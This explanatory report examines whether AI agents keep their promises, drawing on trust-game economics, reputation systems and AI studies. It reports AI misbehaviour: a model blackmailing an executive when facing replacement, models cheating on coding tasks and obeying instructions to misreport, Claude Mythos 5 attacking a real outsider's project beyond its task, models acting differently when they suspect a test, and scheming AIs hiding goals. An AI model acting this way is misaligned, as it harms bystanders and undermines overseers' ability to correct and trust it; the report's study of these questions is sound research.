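Making agents impossible to overrule would prevent principals from cancelling the agents' promises, but it would create a worse risk, because no one could stop an agent that was doing damage, such as deleting a user's inbox. An agent can instead promise only what its principal has authorised and say who can cancel the promise, so that the other party knows who it depends on. For example, a shop's agent could tell a customer, "I've scheduled your refund for Friday, but the shop can still stop it."

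## Whether AI agents have a motive to keep their word

An agent that can do what it promised, remembers the promise and has a principal who doesn't interfere still needs a reason to keep its word when breaking it would benefit the agent. People often have one, because they feel guilty about disappointing others or dislike breaking their word. For a trained model, the questions are whether it feels anything, whether it behaves as if it wanted to avoid disappointing people or breaking its word, and whether it keeps behaving that way when incentives, instructions or further training push against it.

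Credibility depends only on the last two. A gets nothing if B takes the 14, however guilty B feels, and gets 10 on average if B always rolls, even if B feels nothing. But an A who can't see B's instructions has little reason to trust a B that rolls only until its principal tells it to maximise earnings.

### What could stand in for guilt and lie costs

A guilt-averse B needs an estimate of A's confidence, *t*, and a weight on not disappointing A, *g*. A language model can probably supply the estimate, because predicting what people will write often requires working out what they expect. The weight would be whatever makes the model less likely to choose an action the more that action would disappoint someone. Training might produce this weight if the people who rate a model's replies give lower ratings to those that let users down. But raters can penalize only the failures they notice, so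 the model might learn to avoid only visible disappointments. Such a model might have no motive to keep its word in the trust game, where the die hides B's choice from A.

The cost of breaking a promise, *k*, requires less of a model, which would need only a learned tendency to keep its promises. Developers already aim for something close to this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, and OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to mislead users by default. Rules like these mostly govern what a model asserts, and breaking a promise that was sincere when made isn't a lie. A rule could serve as *k* only if it also covered the model's later actions and training made the model follow it.

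### Guilt inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. Each emotion's result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that goes with that emotion in particular.

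Guilt has a vector that makes the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience" and "shame". The researchers also tested it on a message that described a guilty situation without naming guilt, from a user who had been at a party instead of calling their mother on her birthday.

Some of these vectors affect what the model does. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a vector while the model is running, which they call steering. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It used blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this rate and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it, according to Anthropic's summary of the research (2026). The two vectors similarly affected how often the model cheated at programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly.

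The "guilty" vector would function as *g* only if it became active when the model considers breaking a promise, grew stronger when the other party expects more, and made a breach less likely. Anthropic's summary reports steering results for desperation, calm, anger and nervousness, but none for guilt.

The vectors also mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, rather than a lasting mood. A person who has let a friend down may feel bad for days. A model can respond again to a promise that is still in its context, but not to one that was left out when the context was summarized.

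Other researchers doubt how much the vectors reveal. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the detection of emotions in stories using only averages of fixed word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word the same way wherever it appears. With twelve emotions to choose from, this method picked the right one 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Detecting guilt in a story may therefore require little more than information about which words tend to appear together. This criticism concerns what the original vectors represent and does not undermine the steering results.

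Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects that the representations change Claude's output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the best current evidence as evidence about emotion concepts rather than complete emotions. The point about motivation matters most to A. Human guilt is useful to A because it competes with B's wish for the extra 4, and a model could have a detailed concept of guilt that never competes with that wish.

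### Honesty when someone asks for a lie

The behavioural evidence is less encouraging. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates lies from mistakes by finding out what a model believes and then putting it under pressure to say something else. No model in its main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, though the remaining cases can include dodged questions as well as lies. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power got more facts right but weren't more honest.

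The models in this comparison are from early 2025 or before, so the 46% is weak evidence of how honest current models are, but the kind of pressure they were tested under is still relevant. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six types of test in the benchmark. In one, the operator's prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. An agent that makes promises for a company could easily be in this position.

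*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people under this kind of pressure. In one experiment, 390 participants acting as principals wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, with higher reports earning more money. Another 975 people served as human agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. In a second experiment, agents reported a principal's income, and 35% of the reported amount went to the Red Cross as a tax, so under-reporting reduced what the charity received.

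People and GPT-4 both followed instructions to be honest more than 96% of the time. The table shows how often each obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible, with figures from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study.

| Task | Human agents who obeyed | GPT-4 obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting taxable income | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly obeyed instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap to a moral reluctance to cheat that human agents have and machine agents lack. Many of the human agents gave up a bonus rather than lie for someone else, as a person strongly averse to lying would.

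These four models are now old, and none of them had made a promise. The finding still fits the catering contracts, where a few words in the prompt changed how often newer models breached. In both cases, the principal's wishes had more influence than any resistance from the model.

Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's own message. The warnings worked best on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. This gives A little assurance, because the ban has to name the exact misdeed and appear in the principal's message, and the principal can leave it out.

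A principal may not need to ask for dishonesty. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest, but only about 15% chose full honesty when they instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit. A company could likewise tell its agent to maximise profit without mentioning promises, and leave the agent to work out that breaking them makes more money.

In another experiment, principals who could choose an agent by its record preferred agents that had cheated, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Those principals did not need to gain anyone's trust. In the trust game, a principal has good reason to want an agent with a large *k*, but only if A can tell that *k* is large.

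### Knowing that an act is harmful

Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute suggests that asking an agent about its motives can be a poor way to learn them. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was real and not part of the test.

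After about four such edits, when the researchers asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in all but 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

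An agent might likewise answer correctly that breaking a promise to A would be wrong and then break it during a long task. The investigation concerned cyberattacks, so it can't show how often agents would break promises this way.

### The missing experiment

The human experiments could be adapted to test for a motive directly by having a model make the promise. A limited search found no published study that does this. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), models play a trust game, but they take A's position, deciding how much money to hand over, and the instructions don't involve a promise.

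In a version of Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment, the model would write a promise in its own words, and a random draw would then raise or lower what the recipient could expect from the model. A version of Vanberg's experiment would sometimes replace the recipient, after the promise is made, with someone who holds a similar promise from another agent. The results could help distinguish between several explanations for why a model keeps its word.

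| What the model does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Pays more when A expects more, after the same promise | Something like guilt |
| Rolls more often for the A it promised than for another agent's promisee | Something like a cost of breaking its own word |
| Rolls equally often with and without a promise | Generosity or habit |
| Stops rolling when told to maximise earnings | A motive too weak to withstand instructions |

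The experimenters could measure the strength of the motive by raising the temptation. If not rolling paid 20 instead of 14, a B with a *k* of 5 would give in, while a B with a *k* of 12 would still roll. But dollars in a prompt may mean little to a model, so the experimenters would also need temptations that training has taught it to respond to, such as completing an assigned task. To see whether the motive survives retraining, they could train the model further on an unrelated task that rewards profit and run the game again.

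Two problems would remain. First, models were probably trained on accounts of the original experiments, so they might recognise the game and reproduce the published results. Presenting the game as an ordinary delivery contract would make this less likely. Second, a thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand observations of one person than a thousand participants, so a finding about one model might not apply to another.

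### Why outsiders can't easily check

A model can make a promise sound sincere whether or not it will keep it, so A learns little from the promise alone. A could learn more from B's test record. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be dependable (it always keeps its promises) or undependable (it never does). If dependable systems pass a test 95% of the time and undependable ones pass 20% of the time, a pass should raise A's confidence that B is dependable to 83%. But if undependable systems recognise the test and behave well until it ends, they might pass 90% of the time, and a pass should then raise A's confidence only to 51%. When A gets 7 by staying out, it needs to be at least 70% confident to go in, so it would go in only in the first case.

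This has already made results hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers couldn't say with confidence how much of this improvement was real, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs.

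Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but not reliably. In Anthropic's steering experiments, strengthening the "desperate" vector sometimes made the model cheat more while its reasoning still read as calm and methodical. Measuring the vectors might catch this, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a customer or a rival company's agent rarely has. Testing the model under one prompt may not predict how it will behave under another.

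### The case that a superintelligence would break its promises

Checking is even harder when a promise has to bind a system that doesn't exist yet. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical deal with a young AI that people could still shut down. They would let it grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, if it promised to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a future that people would want. The argument for refusing this deal has three premises.

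1. The AI won't value keeping promises for its own sake.
2. Once it is a superintelligence, nobody will be able to punish it for breaking one.
3. People can't tell an AI whose commitment will last from one whose commitment won't.

The argument for the first premise starts with why people keep promises. A good reputation is valuable, but its benefits lie far in the future, and natural selection could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than an ability to calculate exactly when honesty is beneficial. On this view, human honour is a crude shortcut that happened to suit our ancestors, and training a model is a different process that would probably not produce the same shortcut. Even if developers trained an AI to keep deals, it might end up with a distorted version of that goal, as people who evolved to seek nourishing food ended up liking ice cream.

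One reply is that language models, unlike evolution, can learn from human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that models draw on what they have learned about people when playing the part of an assistant, and that could include the human tendency to keep promises. A model's stable reluctance to break its word would also be enough, even if it differed from human honour. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* allows that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals, but predicts that this trait will fail as the system becomes superintelligent. It compares the mature AI to an adult who doesn't feel bound by a promise made at age four. Experiments on current models can't settle whether the trait would fail.

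The second premise is hard to dispute if the superintelligence is beyond human control because, as in the last round of a game, humans could not punish it later for breaking a promise. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* gives the example of European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. But the lack of punishment is decisive only if the AI also has no motive of its own to keep its word. Most of the promisors in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment rolled even though A could not punish them, so the conclusion depends heavily on the first premise.

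The third premise would prevent a deal even if the AI were honest. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* compares people to the buyer of a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working, and the seller's assurances don't help if honest and dishonest sellers give the same ones. An AI might offer tools for inspecting its mind, but people would have to know whether the tools were genuine. Two superintelligences might be able to examine each other well enough to make a deal, but people couldn't examine a superintelligence that well.

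The possible loss is so large that trusting requires much more confidence than in an ordinary trust game. Suppose A gets 5 by staying out and 10 if B keeps its promise to roll, but loses 1,000, instead of getting nothing, if B doesn't roll. A should then go in only if B is more than 99.5% likely to roll. Someone could therefore think that AIs will probably keep their promises and still refuse to rely on this one. This may be the argument's most secure point, because it holds even if the case against AI honour is much too pessimistic.

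### Deals with weaker systems

The argument is much weaker for an AI that people can still reward and punish. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. People would offer to pay such an AI to help make later, more dangerous systems safe. It might reveal its hidden goals, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research.

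The law doesn't treat an AI as a person who can sign contracts, so the money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation could pay right away for help that people can check, such as a demonstration of a hidden ability. It would hold most of the rest until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then have a reason to want people to stay in control, since its payment would depend on that.

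Paying an AI to keep its promises can replace a motive to keep them, but the AI has to believe that people will pay. In the trust game, suppose A promises B a bonus for rolling. Rolling loses B 4, so a selfish B that thinks it has a 50% chance of receiving the bonus will roll only if the bonus is more than 8. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, the bonus has to be more than 40. Redwood Research considers human credibility the central obstacle to such deals and notes that an implausibly generous offer may look like a trick.

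An AI would have good reason to doubt a human's offer, because people control what it sees and remembers, and researchers routinely test models on invented situations. An offer of money for confessing to bad intentions could easily be another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* makes three proposals. Developers would never fake the kinds of situation in which they might want to make a real deal. They would also choose a particular string of text, always be honest with an AI whenever that string appears, and block outsiders from using it. And they would compensate AIs that were harmed by helping people, especially if someone had deceived the AIs.

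These measures would still leave it unclear who had made the deal. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether an agreement with the copy of a model in one conversation would bind the copies in others. Redwood Research suggests putting a summary of the deal in later prompts or training the model on documents about it, but isn't sure that either would work.

The payments could also have bad effects. As Transformer points out, an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming gives an AI a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. And the law professor Peter Salib told Transformer that an AI that confesses risks having its developer modify it or keep it out of use, so even an honest offer may leave the AI worse off.

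Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried a deal of this general kind with Claude 3 Opus. They let the model object to tasks instead of deceiving them, and in some versions an objection could also earn up to $4,000 for causes the model chose. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time and that the researchers donated the $4,000. However, the money had no more effect than an offer to pass the model's objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment shows that people can keep a promise to an AI, but it gives little reason to think that the money motivated the model.

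## Reputation and the identity of AI agents

A company that feels no guilt about letting a customer down may still deliver on time because it wants repeat business. Its reputation consists of what others expect of it, given its record, and the future business that depends on those expectations. An AI agent can respond to this incentive without having feelings, as long as it has an interest in future business. But the incentive fails if nobody can recognise an agent that has broken a promise when they next deal with it.

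### How future dealings make a promise worth keeping

Suppose A and B play the trust game repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability *d*. B promises to roll every time. Unlike in the original game, A finds out whether B did. A goes in as long as B has kept every promise, and stays out for good after the first breach.

By breaking a promise, B gains 4 immediately, because it gets 14 instead of 10. In every later round it gets 5 instead of 10. The expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so a selfish B keeps its promise when

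5 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 4/9, or about 44%. If the chance of another round is 80%, B can expect four more rounds and would lose 20 by breaking its promise to gain 4. If the chance is 40%, B would lose only about 3.3, so it breaks the promise.

Repetition also makes it less risky for A to trust a stranger. In a single game, A should go in only if B is at least 50% likely to roll. Now suppose the game repeats, *d* is 0.8, and B either always keeps its promises or always breaks them. A loses at most 5 by trying B out, because A can stop after one breach, and gains an extra 5 a round for five rounds on average if B is reliable. A should then go in if the chance that B is reliable is more than one in six.

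The die makes reputation less effective. If A can't see B's choice and treats every zero payoff as a breach, the threshold for *d* rises from 44% to about 53%. An honest B also loses A's trust the first time it rolls a 1. With *d* at 80%, A would trust an honest B for three rounds on average instead of five.

A known final round is a worse problem. A selfish B will break its promise in that round, so A will stay out. B then has no reason to keep its promise in the round before, so it will break that one too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

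### Whether people respond to future dealings

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants. They calculated the threshold for *d* in each version of the game as *g*/(1 + *g*). Here *g* is the gain from defecting on a cooperative partner, divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (not sensitivity to guilt). For B in the trust game, *g* is 4/5, which gives the same threshold of 4/9.

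In the first round of their first repeated game, 51% of participants cooperated if *d* was above the threshold and 34% if it was below. In their seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%. The gap grew mostly because participants learned to stop cooperating when *d* was too low for cooperation to benefit them.

About half of them also defected where cooperation could have been the better choice, perhaps because they doubted that their partner would cooperate. In the seventh game, the cooperation rate was 56% in versions where cooperating was the better choice even if the partner was as likely to never cooperate as to cooperate until betrayed. It was 16% in the other versions. A selfish B's incentive to keep its promises likewise depends on whether B expects A to keep coming back.

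Buyers in large online markets rarely meet the same seller twice, so a seller's reputation depends on what other buyers have reported. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, tested how well this works in an experiment with 144 students. If a buyer and a seller didn't trade, each ended up with 35 cents. If the buyer bought and the seller shipped, each ended up with 50 cents. If the seller kept the money without shipping, the seller ended up with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing. Each student played 30 rounds in one of three markets.

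| Market | How often buyers bought | How often they bought from a seller with no history |
|---|---|---|
| New partner each round, no records | 37% | 65% |
| New partner each round, seller's full record shown | 56% | 77% |
| Same partner throughout | 83% | 93% |

In the market with records, buyers bought 65% of the time if the seller had shipped the previous order and 33% if not. Trade collapsed in the last two rounds, when a good record was about to become worthless, so most of the honesty had been strategic. Sellers had kept it up until then even though everyone knew when the game would end. One explanation is that if buyers believe a few sellers are honest by nature, selfish sellers have a reason to imitate them until near the end.

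Records worked less well than having the same partner throughout, although in theory they should work equally well, since a cheating seller loses future business either way. Bolton and colleagues found two reasons for the difference. First, a buyer who tries a new seller takes the risk, while later buyers get most of the benefit of the information. In the market with records, buying from a seller with no history left the buyer with 31 cents on average, compared with 35 cents from not buying. Second, buyers became warier of all sellers after one had cheated them. Even when the current seller had shipped the last order, they bought about 58% of the time if their own last purchase had failed to arrive, compared with 67% if it had arrived.

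### Starting again under a new name

A seller with a bad record may be able to open a new account. Let *q* be the probability that others link a breach to the identity B uses afterwards. If they don't, A trusts B as if nothing had happened. The expected loss from a breach is now only *q* times as large, so B keeps its promise when

*q* ≥ 4(1 − *d*)/(5*d*)

The less future business B expects, the more reliably others must be able to recognise B. If *d* is 0.8, *q* has to be at least 0.2, so even fairly poor detection is enough, but if *d* is 0.5, *q* has to be at least 0.8.

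A could protect itself by distrusting every newcomer, but this punishes honest newcomers too. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that this harm is hard to avoid. In their model, many players meet at random, can change names for free and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept bad treatment from established players, which makes starting again under a new name unattractive. No other stable pattern of behaviour produces significantly more cooperation. Their formula implies that players lose about 5% of the possible gains from cooperation if they stay for ten rounds on average, and about 14% if they stay for four.

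Another option is to charge for new names. In the trust game with *d* at 0.8, suppose B can escape its record at any time by buying a new name for 5. A B that cheats has an 80% chance of needing the new name for another round, so its expected cost is 4, which cancels the gain from a breach. An honest B pays only once and earns an extra 5 a round. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor but honest newcomer.

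Experiments confirm that easy name changes are harmful, though they don't make ratings useless. In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral 2014), buyers could send up to 10 units to a seller, who received three times that amount and could return any part of it. The 288 participants traded in markets with three different rules about ratings.

| Sellers' ratings | Average amount sent | Buyers' average return |
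|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 7.04 | 61% |
| Erasable at no cost | 6.00 | 36% |
| None | 5.16 | 16% |

Sellers who could erase their ratings did so in 28% of rounds, usually when they had one more bad rating than good ones. Sellers who cheated and then erased their ratings earned more than those who shared fairly, but cheating didn't pay when ratings were permanent. The difference between the amounts sent with erasable ratings and with no ratings could be due to chance.

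Even a small fee for hiding one's identity can help sustain cooperation. In *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, Kamei (2015) let players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma hide their identification numbers. When hiding was free, they hid them 30% to 40% of the time, and cooperation was 19 to 32 percentage points lower than when everyone had to show their number. When hiding cost 2 points, players hid only about 3% of the time and cooperation recovered. Defection was still tempting, since a hidden player who defected on a cooperator earned 28 points even with the fee, compared with 25 for mutual cooperation. Kamei suggests that paying to hide may also have been a stronger sign of bad intentions than hiding for free.

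### Why an AI agent's record may not follow it

An operator can give an AI agent a new account and a new name without changing anything else about it. Unless someone checks who is behind the account, *q* may be close to zero. Operators can also replace agents often, and in Friedman and Resnick's model, distrust of newcomers does more harm when turnover is high.

If each copy of an agent has its own record, the operator can discard any copy caught cheating, but if all copies share one record, a single breach can be very expensive. Suppose a firm's agent has 1,000 customers who would all leave after learning of one broken promise. Cheating one customer gains the firm 4 and costs it 5,000 in every later round. But cheating all of them at once gains 4,000 for the same loss, so the threshold for *d* is 4/9 again. A shared record is therefore much better at preventing occasional breaches than at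 stopping a firm that plans to take the money and close down.

Updating an agent can make its track record misleading. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions, and a "scaffold" that gives it tools and services such as memory. Changing any of these can change what the agent does, even if its name stays the same. For example, in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than its successor did.

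A could ignore an agent's old record after each update, but that would also let the agent's operator escape the consequences of earlier breaches. If an update occurs with probability *u* before each new round, B keeps its promise only when *d*(1 − *u*) is at least 4/9. With *d* at 0.5, even a 12% chance of an update makes breaking the promise worthwhile. If A keeps relying on the old record, A may be trusting a system that now behaves differently.

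An AI agent may also have no stake in future business, because the money goes to its principal and the copy that made the promise may stop running when the conversation ends. The agent will protect its principal's reputation only if its training or instructions lead it to. An instruction to earn as much as possible from the current deal has the same effect as setting *d* to zero. A principal can instead remind the agent of future business, as some prompts in the catering experiments did, but can later delete that reminder.

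### What a record of an AI agent can include

AI agents' track records could be much more complete than people's. Buyers on eBay left feedback on only about half of their purchases, according to a study that Bolton and colleagues cite. Software can log every promise an agent makes, when it was due and what the agent did. The promisee or an independent party also needs a copy of the log, because an operator who held the only copy could delete the broken promises.

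Agents that run on the same model and configuration can also pool their records. If a human seller has kept 30 promises out of 30, the true breach rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. If an agent has kept a million out of a million, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about three in a million. This assumes that the next promise is like the earlier ones. An agent that has issued a million $20 refunds hasn't shown what it would do with $200,000. Some sellers in Wibral's experiment seem to have exploited this by returning money at first to build a good rating, then cheating before they changed their name.

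A tester can put an agent in the same situation a thousand times, changing only the size of the temptation, which is impossible with a human seller. Such tests could fill gaps in the agent's record, such as a lack of large refunds. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that some models change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Logs of real transactions are less prone to this problem, but they include only the temptations that arose with actual customers.

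### Whose reputation is at stake

When a shop's AI agent breaks a promise, the customer might blame the agent, the shop that deployed it or the company that developed the model. The agent's name is the weakest guarantee, because the shop can replace it with almost no effort or expense. An established shop would find it harder to change its own name. It also profits from future customers and controls the agent's instructions, so it has a reason to prevent breaches and some power to do so.

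The developer's reputation depends on many more promises, because thousands of firms may use the same model. A developer whose models often broke promises could lose all those firms as customers. But one missing refund barely affects a large developer, and it may not be the developer's fault. The shop may have told the agent to delay refunds or failed to connect it to the payment system.

Blaming the wrong party for a breach weakens the responsible party's incentive to keep its promises. If customers blame the model whenever an agent breaks a promise, a shop that profits from breaches shares the reputational damage with every other firm using that model. Buyers in a study by Bolton and colleagues spread blame similarly, as one seller's cheating made them less willing to buy from the next. A useful record would therefore name the firm, the model version and the configuration, so that others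 could compare the same model across firms and the same firm across models.

The firm's reputation is still the most useful of the three for most customers, provided the firm expects to stay in business. A new firm with no customers to lose has no more reason to honour its agent's promises than the owner of an anonymous account does.

### Identifiers, registries and signed credentials

A record can follow an agent only if others can recognise the agent. The simplest tool for this is a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that two messages came from a holder of the same private key. Registries and credentials add information about who controls the key.

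| Tool | What it can tell A | What A still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, such as a public key | The same key signed an earlier promise | Whether the operator has other keys |
| Registry, a shared list of agents | Who registered the agent and what others have reported about it | Whether the reports are honest and complete |
| Signed credential, a statement by a third party | For example, that a named shop operates the agent and lets it refund up to $100 | Whether the agent will keep its promises |

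Some of these tools already exist. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it, and the operator can sign the card. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, sets out public registries of agents' identities, feedback about them and checks of their work. But if anyone can register an agent, a clean record may mean only that the agent is new, and an operator could have its own agents give one another good reviews.

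There is still no general system for identifying agents. Reid and colleagues, writing for Australia's industry department in August 2026, list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that safety measures depend on. They also distinguish between markets where several organisations have agreed on rules and open environments with no central authority. A market with agreed rules could require every firm to register and could ban any that kept breaking promises. Nobody has that power over all agents on the open internet.

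Requiring operators to use their real names everywhere would raise *q*, but it would also expose people with good reasons for privacy, such as someone whose agent asks about an illness. Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to keep a lasting record without revealing a name. Each person could get only one identifier per marketplace, through a procedure they explain by analogy to an envelope and carbon paper.

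1. The participant writes a new identifier on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name.
2. An intermediary checks that this person hasn't already received an identifier for the marketplace, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet inside.
3. The participant takes out the sheet and uses the signed identifier in the marketplace.

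An intermediary can issue identifiers so that it knows who has one but not which one, while other participants see only the identifier. Encryption can do this electronically. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one identifier per operator rather than per agent, since an operator can create as many agents as it likes, and all of an operator's agents would then share one record. An operator could still get a second identifier by setting up a new company, so the cost of doing that would act as the entry fee.

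### Whether language models respond to each other's records

Reputation gives B a reason to keep its promises only if A treats a reliable B better than an unreliable one. When A is also an AI agent, whether it does so depends on how language models use records. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including a trust game. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, were told to maximise their own points. In the repeated versions, the chance of another round was 80% and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds.

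The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round, no help | 7% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners, with the partner's record | 32% |
| New partners, with the partner's record and those of its earlier partners | 23% |
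| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what players do | 80% |

In theory, a selfish player could have cooperated throughout under all of these arrangements except the single round. In the trust game, for example, the second player gained 10 by cheating but stood to lose 24 in later rounds. Repetition helped, and it helped more when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others. The share then rose from 59% to 99%.

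Records helped much less than repeated dealings with the same partner, as in Bolton and colleagues' experiment with people. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Only first-round partners had no history, so this may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation after that round. Even so, a record can't do much for an agent if cooperating earns it no more trust than it started with.

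Records worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. They also worked better when the models saw fewer past rounds, possibly because the models had trouble using long histories. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use records better.

In the trust game, suppose an AI agent in A's position is only 30 percentage points more likely to go in with B if B has kept its promises than if B has broken one. After a breach, B then loses 1.5 in each later round instead of 5, and the threshold for *d* rises from 44% to about 73%. B would need much more future business to have a reason to keep its word, even if everyone could identify it perfectly.

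## How people respond to promises from AI agents

An AI agent's promise does no good if the promisee doesn't believe it, however reliable the agent is. In the trust game, a sceptical A who stays out when B would have kept 90% of its promises gives up 4 on average, and an A who trusts a B that keeps only 10% of them also loses 4 on average.

### Agreements with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos ran the prisoner's dilemma experiment described at the start, in which people chatted with GPT-5.2 and then played against it. Each of the 234 participants played seven matches, either against the model or against other people, and knew which. The model had no memory of earlier matches.

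| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before the match | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

One chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one point more. The chat changed people's behavior much more than the model's. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about nine in ten matches, even when it couldn't chat. Participants facing the silent model could have cooperated profitably from the start but had no way of knowing this. When cooperation broke down in their matches, the participant had almost always defected first. The chat seems to have helped mainly by letting the model tell participants that it would cooperate, which it was going to do anyway.

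Anwar and Georgalos didn't have people play each other without chat, so the experiment can't show whether talk helps more with a machine or with a person. They also held the sessions with the silent model and with human partners in Birmingham, and the other sessions in Lancaster. Differences between the two groups of students are unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, but they could explain some of the model's 8-point lead over human partners, which is at the edge of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches.

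The researchers also estimated which strategies best fit people's choices. Without chat, about 40% of participants always defected, and another 40% cooperated until their partner defected and then defected for good. A single chat nearly eliminated the first strategy and raised the share using the second to 56%.

When participants could chat before every round, their most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move (40%). With GPT-5.2, they most often cooperated whatever the partner did (also 40%, compared with 15% with a person). This difference may not reflect greater trust in GPT-5.2, because the two strategies produce identical choices until somebody defects. Only 16% of the rounds in the GPT-5.2 matches came after a defection, so participants may have had few chances to retaliate.

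Anwar and Georgalos also report that people kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate if the other side did, but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish a defection. However, these figures combine messages from people and the model, and the model wrote nearly all of them. Based on the published percentages for the sessions with chat before every round, people made only about 14 of roughly 560 threats and about 10 of roughly 520 conditional promises.

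The rates therefore mostly describe GPT-5.2, which cooperated when it had promised to but often didn't punish defections after threatening to. Participants cooperated in 85% of rounds, so they probably kept most of their promises too, but the rates don't measure that. If people learn that an agent's threats are often empty, they have less reason to keep their promises to it.

### Promises that ChatGPT writes and people make

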